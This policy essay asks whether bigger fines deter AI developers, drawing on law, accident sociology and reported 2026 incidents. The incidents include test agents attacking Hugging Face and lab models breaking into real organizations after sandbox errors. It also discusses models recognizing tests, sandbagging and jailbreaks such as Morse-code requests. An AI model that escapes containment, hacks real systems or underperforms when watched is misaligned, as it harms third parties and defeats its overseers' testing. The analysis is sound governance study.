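OpenAI denied the violation. It said the framework requires the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests or in the judgment of its experts.

The system card, published on the day of the launch, supports each side in part. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of a model's autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. It also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests.

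If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI comes close to admitting the breach when it describes its internal monitoring. If OpenAI's reading is correct, whether there was a breach depends on how long the model could work alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours, which seems like a lot of autonomy. But OpenAI had no robust threshold for how much was too much, so an outsider can't show that the model crossed it.

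Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. That seems fair, since OpenAI wrote the rule and chose the launch date.

The allegation over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have led to no ruling or penalty. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, renewed the accusation in July, pointing out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had plainly worked alone for a long time. Bonta's suit centers on the July attack, and the first page of his complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

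The public record fits three explanations. OpenAI may have known that its framework covered the model and launched anyway, as Alder would have done. Its staff may have honestly believed that a model with limited autonomy didn't need the safeguards, which would make them more like Cedar's staff. Or nobody may have compared the framework with the launch plan until it was too late to build any safeguards, as happens at Elm. Messages written before the launch could help show which is true. SB 53 allows a penalty in all three cases if OpenAI failed to follow its framework, but a larger penalty would have been most likely to change the decision in the first case.

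### Minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. The Business Times had reported more than $40 billion the month before. OpenAI would take in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes at $70 billion a year, or about every 13 minutes at $40 billion.

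It is better to compare the maximum fine with the value of an earlier launch, because revenue is not profit and neither one measures what a developer gains by skipping a particular test. If a new model increased revenue by just 1%, launching it a day early would bring in between $1.1 million and $1.9 million, depending on which revenue figure is right. One day's extra sales could cover the maximum fine for a single violation, even if the state caught every breach.

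Bonta's suit relies on other laws, whose fixed penalties are even smaller. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is asking for $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to find 400 violations to reach $1 million. He also wants the court to order secure testing environments and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those orders could cost the company far more than the civil penalties.

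Taking away profits is closer to what theorists of corporate crime recommend. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Battle for our Souls*, argue that sanctions must eliminate a company's *expected* profit from misconduct. If Alder has to give up its $50 million only when the state catches it, and that happens one time in ten, it still expects to keep $45 million. At that rate of detection, eliminating the expected profit would take the same $500 million sanction as before. Taking the $50 million would be enough only if the state caught every breach.

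Arlen and Kornhauser don't think fines on companies are enough. Governments acting alone detect too little misconduct, so the law should give companies a reason to report their own breaches and cooperate with investigators. The employees responsible should also face a substantial risk of conviction. People make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, and they tend to follow their self-interest unless something about the situation makes the law hard to ignore.

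At Alder, the manager who cancels the test may get a bonus for the launch and leave before the state sues. The American AI laws and the EU's Article 101 fine the developer, so they affect that manager only if Alder changes the manager's own incentives. Personal liability would be more direct, but it could also make employees more reluctant to record a concern. Arlen and Kornhauser write about misconduct that employees commit knowingly or intentionally, so their argument doesn't extend to Birch.

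A company that expects enormous gains from being the first to build a far more capable AI may accept any fine a state could realistically collect.

### A dangerous technology and a dangerous decision

AI developers' public warnings mostly show that they know AI poses risks in general, not that they know a particular model is dangerous. Altman can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and also believe, perhaps correctly, that launching GPT-5.3-Codex won't. Similarly, a carmaker knows that cars kill people every year but may not know that the brakes on its latest model are faulty.

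Bonta tries to close this gap in his complaint by alleging that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, deliberately left out protections while testing them, and used a testing environment with exploitable flaws. If he can prove that the people who approved the tests knew all this, he will have shown that they knew much more than that AI is dangerous in general. But he also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A penalty might have changed a decision to ignore those signs, but if OpenAI missed them, the failure may have been organizational, and a larger fine would help only if it led the company to watch more closely.

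Vague rules make it harder to prove that a developer knowingly broke them, although a developer can also knowingly leave its rules vague. After the July attack, several experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to be Critical, a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when she asked whether they were. Johnston thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, but he accepted that the framework left room for dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack might not have involved the most severe kind.

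### Changing the promise

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks, so Anthropic appears to have given up a costly precaution without breaking a rule, and a higher fine for violations would not have applied.

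The possibility of rewriting the plan limits what any fine can achieve. Alder has three choices. It can run the test and give up a gain of *G*, skip the test and face an expected penalty of *p* × *F*, or remove the test from its plan and suffer whatever criticism, lost business and resignations follow. Call the cost of that last choice *W*. Alder will run the test only if

*p* × *F* > *G* and *W* > *G*

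Suppose *G* is $50 million and *W* is $20 million. If the expected penalty is $10 million, Alder breaks its promise. If the legislature raises the expected penalty to $60 million, Alder drops the promise instead. The fine has deterred the violation, but Alder still releases the model untested.

Public attention can raise *W*, and the duty to explain a change probably helps. Legislators could also remove the third choice by requiring the test themselves, as the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks partly does. The argument for tougher penalties is therefore much stronger when the state, rather than the developer, decides what the penalties enforce.

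### Sincere objections

Some developers may refuse a precaution because they think it would make the world less safe. If a careful company pauses and a careless one continues, the careless company may have the most powerful model. Anthropic's new condition about its lead over competitors fits this reasoning. OpenAI has a different argument for releasing models widely. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed". They compared AI to the car, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving.

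A company that acts on such a belief resembles a political citizen more than an amoral calculator. But both beliefs are also profitable. An executive whose wealth depends on the next launch will find it easy to believe that launching is good for everyone, and may be sincere in saying so.

One way to test the belief is to offer the company a rule that also binds its rivals. If it objected to pausing only because others would continue, it should welcome the rule. A calculating company might also welcome it, hoping to gain from the burden on others, but would probably oppose strong inspections of its own work. OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" is only mildly encouraging on this test, because the letter calls for tools to pace development, and supporting the creation of a tool commits a company to much less than agreeing to use it.

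OpenAI's argument about broad release is an objection to delay itself, so penalties that restrain competitors would not address it. A regulator would have to persuade OpenAI on the merits or impose the rule over its objection.

### Recklessness and willful blindness

Defenders of tougher penalties can reply that a developer can act willfully without being certain that a step is dangerous or illegal. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court said that "willful" violations of civil statutes generally include reckless ones. A company is reckless if it runs an unjustifiably high risk that it knows about, or that is so obvious that it should know. A developer that launches a model despite strong warnings can therefore be reckless even if it hopes that no harm will result.

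The same case shows the limits of the reply. Safeco, an insurer, had failed to send certain notices to new customers because it thought the statute didn't require them. The Court held that Safeco was wrong but not reckless, since the statute was unclear and Safeco's reading was reasonable. OpenAI might make the same argument about its framework, though unlike Safeco, it wrote the text itself. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), which concerned a law against defrauding the government, the Court looked at what the company believed at the time. Under that approach, a reasonable reading invented afterward would not help a developer whose own messages showed that it thought it was breaking the rule.

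These cases interpret federal statutes, and SB 53 lets the state penalize a developer for breaking its framework even if the developer was not reckless. But Arlen and Kornhauser note that many American states and foreign countries hold a company liable for most serious crimes only if its board or senior managers authorized, condoned or recklessly tolerated them.

A developer might also try to avoid learning of a risk by not looking for it. The doctrine of willful blindness treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though he knew it. Under *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court found this sufficient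 to establish willful blindness.

Alder would meet both requirements if its managers thought the model could probably help an amateur make a biological weapon and canceled the test so that nobody could confirm it. If they instead put the chance at 2%, canceling the test would not be willful blindness, because 2% is not a high probability. It could still be reckless, because the possible harm is so large and finding out would take only six weeks. Recklessness is the more useful standard for catastrophic risks because even a small chance of catastrophe can be unacceptable.

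Willful blindness also doesn't create a duty to test. It substitutes for knowledge when a law punishes people for doing something knowingly, so there must already be a law against what the developer did. It requires suspicion too, so it wouldn't apply to Birch's engineers if they never imagined that their model could cause the harm it did.

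## The view that disaster would come from hazards nobody understood in time

Some people expect the worst AI disasters to come from companies that try to be safe but misjudge the danger. If this view is right, heavier penalties will prevent few of those disasters.

A penalty deters people only if they believe they are breaking a rule or risking harm, and people who have misjudged a danger may believe neither. Legislators and regulators learn about AI from much the same research as developers do, so a danger missing from that research will probably be missing from the rules as well. A company can then cause a disaster while complying with every rule.

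Fining a company for the harm itself, whether or not it broke a rule, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose Birch could remove the danger by delaying its launch, at a cost of $50 million, and would owe $1.2 billion if its model caused a disaster. If *b* is the probability of disaster as Birch's managers see it, they will delay when

*b* × $1.2 billion > $50 million

The true probability might be 10%, which would make the expected fine $120 million, well above the cost of the delay. But if the managers think the chance is one in a million, they would estimate the expected fine at $1,200, or $12,000 if the fine were ten times as large. They would delay the launch only if the fine exceeded $50 trillion.

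Better rules are hard to write for the same reason. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that AI's risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that regulators have limited expertise. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, because detailed rules soon go out of date. A broad principle might cover what Birch did, but Birch's staff would have looked at their test results and concluded that they were following it.

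SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations may already be becoming outdated. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) mentioned that figure as a possible first way to identify the most advanced models. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this may make thresholds based on training less effective. A dangerous model could fall below the threshold even if nobody tried to evade it.

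### Capabilities that developers discover late

Anderljung and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why AI developers might be surprised. Their "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release.

A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Examples in 2023 included unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real. If they are, testing a small model reveals little about whether a larger one will be dangerous.

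After a model's release, users find things that its developer missed. They discovered that models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI launched GPT-3, they also discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. This is partly because users have far more conversations with a model than testers do. If a behavior occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while 100 million public conversations should produce it about 100 times.

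Most of those early surprises were harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a more worrying one, in which a model consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example, in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

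### What it means to pass a test

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability by watching the model use it, but a model's failure to use a capability is much weaker evidence that it is absent. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that models that fail a task without tools often succeed when testers give them better tools and supporting software. A low score may therefore reflect the testers' skill as much as the model's limits.

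Testers also often have to measure a substitute for the danger itself. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers can't let amateurs try to build a biological weapon, so they might check whether a model helps people with a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Benchmarks can also miss faults. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed.

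A model that passes a test for dangerous capabilities may still have one. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects it 60% of the time with no false alarms. The test will catch 12 of the 20 dangerous models and pass the other 8, along with the 80 harmless ones. So 8 of the 88 models that pass, or about 9%, are dangerous.

Running several different tests would normally help. If one test misses 40% of dangerous models, only 6.4% would get past three independent tests of the same quality. But the tests are not independent if a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, because the same dangerous model could then pass all three.

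Some evidence supports this possibility. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that models have underperformed in experiments, deliberately or not, which is known as sandbagging. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from IAPS, OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can already recognize tests with high reliability, and that some models reason about how to respond strategically. Bengio and colleagues caution that behavior in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use, but such behavior still makes a good test score less reassuring.

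Developers sometimes launch a model with doubts about its abilities unresolved, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

None of this proves that today's models pose an undetected catastrophic risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't show that a dangerous capability exists, and that a model capable of harm may have little tendency to cause it. Expecting disaster from a misunderstood hazard requires some reason to think that careful engineers can be badly wrong about a machine they have tested, and sociologists who study accidents have offered several.

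### Three theories of accidents

Until the late 1970s, explaining technological disasters was almost entirely a job for engineers. The British sociologist Barry Turner helped change that with *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually followed a long series of warnings that nobody had acted on, and he called these disasters failures of foresight. People have to simplify to do their work, so they easily overlook a warning that doesn't fit their picture of the danger. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, stresses that Turner's theory is optimistic in one respect, since somebody could, in principle, have prevented a disaster that had warnings.

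In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that small, ordinary failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A blocked filter leaked moisture, which interrupted the flow of cooling water. Backup valves that should have helped were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve failed, and another indicator misled the operators about the failure.

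Any one combination of small faults may be a one-in-a-billion event, but a complicated machine has a great many possible combinations. If there are a billion of them and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. Perrow thought the danger was greatest in systems whose parts interact in unfamiliar ways and too quickly for people to have much time to intervene. A large group of AI agents that exchange messages and act within seconds could have both features. Fining people for each small fault would accomplish little, because every working system has many of them. Perrow thought the only certain protection was not to build some systems at all.

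John Downer, also a sociologist, added a third type, the "epistemic accident", which happens because a technical belief turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it at the time. He set out the idea in *Anatomy of a Disaster* and in a published article, *737-Cabriolet*. Engineers learn from an epistemic accident that something they believed about the world is wrong, whereas they learned nothing new about valves from the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

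Epistemic accidents are more likely with new technology, because engineers have less experience with it. They are also likely to happen again, since every machine built on the same false belief has the same flaw. The Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, and investigators couldn't work out why. They traced the problem to metal fatigue around the plane's square windows only after another Comet crashed in April.

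Both features make Downer's theory fit frontier AI well. The best models improve significantly from one month to the next, so engineers have little time to gain experience with any of them. Failures could also recur faster than in aviation. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and other industries, so one fault can cause failures in many places at once. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from hundreds of accidents over several decades. AI developers may not get the same chance if the first accident is a catastrophe.

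### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's own example is a Boeing 737 flying over Hawaii on April 28, 1988. The plane had just reached 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the plane to her death. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, but the pilots landed the plane on Maui.

Boeing's engineers knew that an aircraft's skin can crack with age and had designed for it. They divided the fuselage into ten-inch squares edged with metal "tear straps", which would stop a crack from spreading and make the skin flap open. Air would then escape in a controlled way, and the damage would be obvious. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

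They also tested it. They drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as expected. They pressurized and depressurized another section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the plane's planned life, without producing a major crack.

The Aloha plane had made 89,680 flights, which put its fuselage through only about 60% as many pressure cycles as Boeing's test. But Boeing had tested a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry building, and the Aloha plane had spent its 19 years in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had failed in places, which let moisture in and put more of the load on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at one rivet after another, then suddenly joined into a crack too long for the tear straps to stop.

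The inspection rules relied on the same false belief. *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a special inspection program for older 737s that was due to take effect by 1985. The program left out the thin fuselage skin because its designers assumed that any rupture would be safe and easy to see. Defenders of the misunderstood-hazard view expect the same pattern in AI, where a company could obey a safety rule that rests on the company's own mistake.

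The rest of the story fits the view less well. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the damage, according to its investigation summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. The board, which reached its findings by a 4–1 vote, also blamed laxity at Boeing and the FAA, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

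Aloha's maintenance had plenty of faults. The airline scheduled major inspections by hours in the air, but cracks grow mainly with the number of flights, and Aloha's planes made such short trips that they accumulated flights about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. Aloha also split an inspection that usually takes weeks into 52 parts and did some of them overnight, when everybody knew the planes had to fly the next day. Boeing had warned Aloha about the "deteriorated condition" of its most heavily used 737s. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but didn't tell the crew.

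A large enough fine might have made Aloha inspect its planes properly, but the FAA's 1987 inspection order didn't require anyone to check the joint that tore open. The order covered only two other joints, and investigators found cracks along one of them that the airline should have detected. Boeing had recommended inspecting many more joints, and cracks had already appeared on some of those.

Both the false belief and the poor maintenance probably mattered. The belief may have made the maintenance worse, since a cracked skin seems less urgent to someone who thinks it will flap open harmlessly.

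Downer accepts that people can dispute his reading of the accident, but he argues that epistemic accidents must exist anyway because engineers have to rely on beliefs that could be false. That seems right, but it doesn't show that such accidents are common. Downer thinks they are only a small part of a larger group of failures, many of which result from organizational errors. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, for example, he says a simple, preventable error caused a panel to blow off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. Under his theory, AI developers have an excuse only when they had good reasons for what they believed.

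### Who is ignorant, and of what

"Nobody understood the danger" can describe three quite different situations.

Someone else may know about a hazard that the firm does not. For example, a competitor may have already found that its own model answers dangerous questions in Morse code.

People may know that a hazard exists without knowing how serious it is. In the Aloha case, the industry knew by 1988 that the joints corroded and cracked but didn't fully understand what that could lead to. Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons is similar. Every frontier developer knows that a model might help an amateur build such a weapon, but nobody is sure how much help a given model provides.

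Finally, a hazard may be unknown to everyone, so no one can test for it, write a rule against it or warn Birch. The case against relying on penalties is strongest here, and the main objections to that case mostly concern the other two situations.

### Somebody may have known

A company's headquarters is often unaware of a danger that its testers have seen. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and that much of this information never leaves the company. If a tester at Birch saw the dangerous behavior and wrote it down, fear of a fine might have made her managers read what she wrote. Her warning could still have failed to reach headquarters, or her colleagues could have become so used to similar warnings that they stopped noticing them, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the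 normalization of deviance.

Warnings are much easier to recognize after a disaster. Suppose Birch's testers recorded 400 strange results before the launch, and one of them was a sign of the coming accident. That note will look damning when investigators find it later, but when the tester wrote it, it looked like the other 399. Downer argues against Turner that there may be nothing to distinguish a warning from the ordinary mess of a system that works.

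This defense is stronger for a small airline than for a rich AI developer. If each strange result takes one engineer a week to investigate, 50 engineers could get through all 400 in eight weeks. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford that, and a penalty for ignoring test results might persuade it to do so. It is less certain that the engineers would understand what they found. Aloha's staff had seen the corrosion on their planes without recognizing how serious it was.

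### Choosing to continue without knowing

A developer can also be aware that it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company that had the same doubt and launched without safeguards would be making a choice that the prospect of a fine can influence. If the risk were high enough, the launch might also be reckless.

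Developers can build their uncertainty into their rules. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating a test score as a lower bound on what a model can do and leaving a safety margin above it. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, might gain 5 points before its next test, and might gain another 10 with better tools, the developer should stop or add safeguards at 65. If the law required that margin, a company that launched a model scoring 70 would be breaking a rule, much as Alder did, and a large enough fine could deter it.

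Margins work only for known kinds of hazard, because nobody can measure a hazard they haven't thought of. Birch's managers may admit that any launch could go wrong in some unforeseen way, but that is equally true of the launches that turn out to be harmless, so they can't use it to decide which model to hold back. Downer similarly argues that no plane would ever take off if airlines waited until engineers had settled every disagreement and knew every fact.

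Someone who fears a permanent loss of human control could reply that the comparison is unfair, because society can survive a plane crash and learn from it. It may be better never to launch certain AI models than to take even a small chance of losing control for good. This is a serious reply, but it supports a ban or a long delay, in line with Perrow's advice about systems too dangerous to build. Penalties would have a clear use under a ban. It would turn Birch's problem into a compliance problem, because a company that launched anyway would know it was breaking the law.

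Deciding when to impose the ban is difficult. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave the public unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

### Ignorance that is cheap to cure

Some ignorance is hard to excuse because it would be so easy to remove. Anyone can test an AI system by typing a question in Morse code. Boeing could just as easily have shown the FAA its critical review of Aloha's maintenance, but it preferred to discuss the findings only with the airline, and the FAA's inspector couldn't get access to them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that AI companies may find it in their own interest to warn one another about a globally dangerous system. Where they don't, a law could require them to report the hazards they find and fine those that keep quiet. Companies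 that didn't know about the hazards would benefit.

The usual answer, that a test is cheap only after somebody has thought of it, is partly true, but automation has made it less convincing. If a developer lists 1,000 dangerous requests, 50 languages and 20 ways to disguise a question, it can try all million combinations for $100,000 at ten cents each. The tests would catch Morse code if it were on the list. The hard part is knowing what to list, and a penalty may give a company a reason to think harder about that without telling it what to include.

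How much penalties reduce the risk from misunderstood hazards therefore depends on how much of that risk comes from each type of hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that penalties prevent 30% of the risk from hazards known in kind but not in size, 20% of the risk from hazards unknown only to the firm, and 2% of the risk from hazards unknown to everyone. If these types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total risk from misunderstood hazards, penalties reduce that total risk by about 21%. If they make up 10%, 10% and 80%, the reduction is about 7%.

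Nobody can find the right mixture by examining a list of AI hazards, because the list includes only hazards somebody has already thought of.

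## The view that developers mean well but cannot run their own safeguards

People who hold the third view of AI risk expect disaster to come from companies like Elm, which meant to run its test but lost track of it. Staff at such a company may notice a problem, but their warning never reaches anyone who can stop a launch. Someone may set up a safeguard wrongly, or the company may outgrow its ability to check its own work.

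On this view, a developer's capacity matters more than the size of the fine. Elm's managers already wanted the test to happen. A larger fine makes them want it more, but they still have the same staff and the same gap in the organization chart.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person was trying to do. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a technician means to block one network connection and blocks the one next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to block the connection. In a mistake, the technician does what he planned, but the plan is bad. He might leave the connection open because he believes another team blocks it.

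A violation is a deliberate departure from a practice that keeps a dangerous system safe, though the person rarely wants to cause harm. Because violations are deliberate, penalties suit them best. James Reason distinguished exceptional violations, which happen once in unusual circumstances, from routine ones, which have become habits. He attributed routine violations to people's tendency to take the easiest path and to workplaces that rarely punish shortcuts or reward people for avoiding them.

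Suppose Elm's rules require a network engineer to confirm that each test environment has no internet connection. The engineer takes two days to reply, and the testers have three days to finish everything. One tester skips the confirmation and nothing bad happens. Six months later, new employees learn the job without hearing of the rule. Firing the first tester would leave her replacement facing the same deadline, but making the check automatic would remove the reason to skip it.

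Even on Reason's account, a fine might help by persuading an employer to change a workplace where shortcuts are tolerated.

Reason also distinguished operators' errors from "latent" failures, which designers and managers create earlier and which may do no harm for years. He thought operators mostly inherit these defects. Penalizing the last person to operate the system will therefore often miss the people who made the accident likely.

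### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known study of a well-meaning organization that failed. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

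NASA and Thiokol came to accept the faulty joint over nine years:

1. In 1977, a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly, when the designers had expected it to close. Some Marshall engineers criticized the design, but after more tests the two organizations agreed that the joint would seal.
2. In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with a ring that hot gas had eroded by about 0.05 inches. The ring had still sealed, so flights continued.
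3. In December 1982, NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. It issued a formal waiver a few months later so that the shuttle could keep flying.
4. In early 1984, engineers found more erosion. They calculated that it could not exceed 0.09 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. Erosion below that limit became acceptable.
5. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot beyond the first ring in two joints. Some suspected the cold, but the second ring had held.
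6. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that a first ring in another type of joint had failed to seal and that gas had damaged the second. Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

The evening before the *Challenger* launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Marshall's managers replied that the data didn't establish a link between cold and leaks, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and signed a recommendation to launch.

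Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Whenever the joint did something its design didn't allow for, engineers investigated, found a reason to tolerate it, and began to treat it as normal. They then judged the next anomaly against the last one they had accepted. The overall change would have alarmed someone who saw only the first and last steps, but the engineers made it gradually.

Vaughan found that much of what looked like rule-breaking at NASA was the agency's own procedure. For example, NASA granted waivers for many shuttle parts, and each one required a technical justification. The demand for numbers on the last evening was also normal at Marshall. Many people thought NASA's managers were amoral calculators who had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan began with a similar suspicion and expected to find broken rules. But the engineers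 who objected that evening had supported earlier flights with the same joint, and a calculating manager should have seen that losing a shuttle would harm NASA far more than waiting for a warmer day.

The final warning also never reached the officials with authority over the launch. Marshall's managers did not tell them that Thiokol's engineers had opposed launching, because the managers considered the matter settled once Thiokol had signed off.

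Incentives still played a part in Vaughan's account. NASA had promised more flights than it could easily manage, and she thought the pressure to meet the schedule shaped what its staff regarded as reasonable. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch, blamed the managers for overruling him. But a penalty for breaking safety rules would have had little to apply to before the accident, because the paperwork was in order.

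SB 53 allows a similar sequence. A developer might set a limit on a dangerous capability, find that its new model slightly exceeds the limit, conclude after careful study that the model is still safe, and publish a higher limit with its reasons. It could do this for five models in a row without violating the law.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and their shared contractor

Frontier developers hire a security company called Irregular to test their unreleased models' hacking ability on invented targets. In 2026, it emerged that some tests had accidentally given models internet access, and that models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had broken into real organizations. The breaches fell far short of the deaths or damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. They are still useful evidence because the companies already knew that hacking tests need containment and wanted to provide it.

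Anthropic looked for such breaches only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which involved three organizations, a model had gained access to a real organization's systems. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

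Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about it, but it accepted part of the responsibility. The two companies could have checked all the connections before testing began, watched the tests as they ran, or read the records more thoroughly afterward.

The check beforehand would probably have taken the least work. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterward. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six breaches. An even chance would have required a sample of about 15,400.

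A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a fuller account of what had gone wrong. The company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Separately, it reported that by spring it was producing training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns, faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

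Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new practices. By default, these require testers to block internet access, verify the block before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate independently. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now partly blamed recklessness in the models.

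Meta said much less when it announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular (Reuters, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed person who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

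Google's model broke into three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google confirmed the breaches publicly only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to the Journal, as quoted by Willison (2026), Google saw no need for a public disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognized that a target was real. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google made sure the three companies knew and that it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing.

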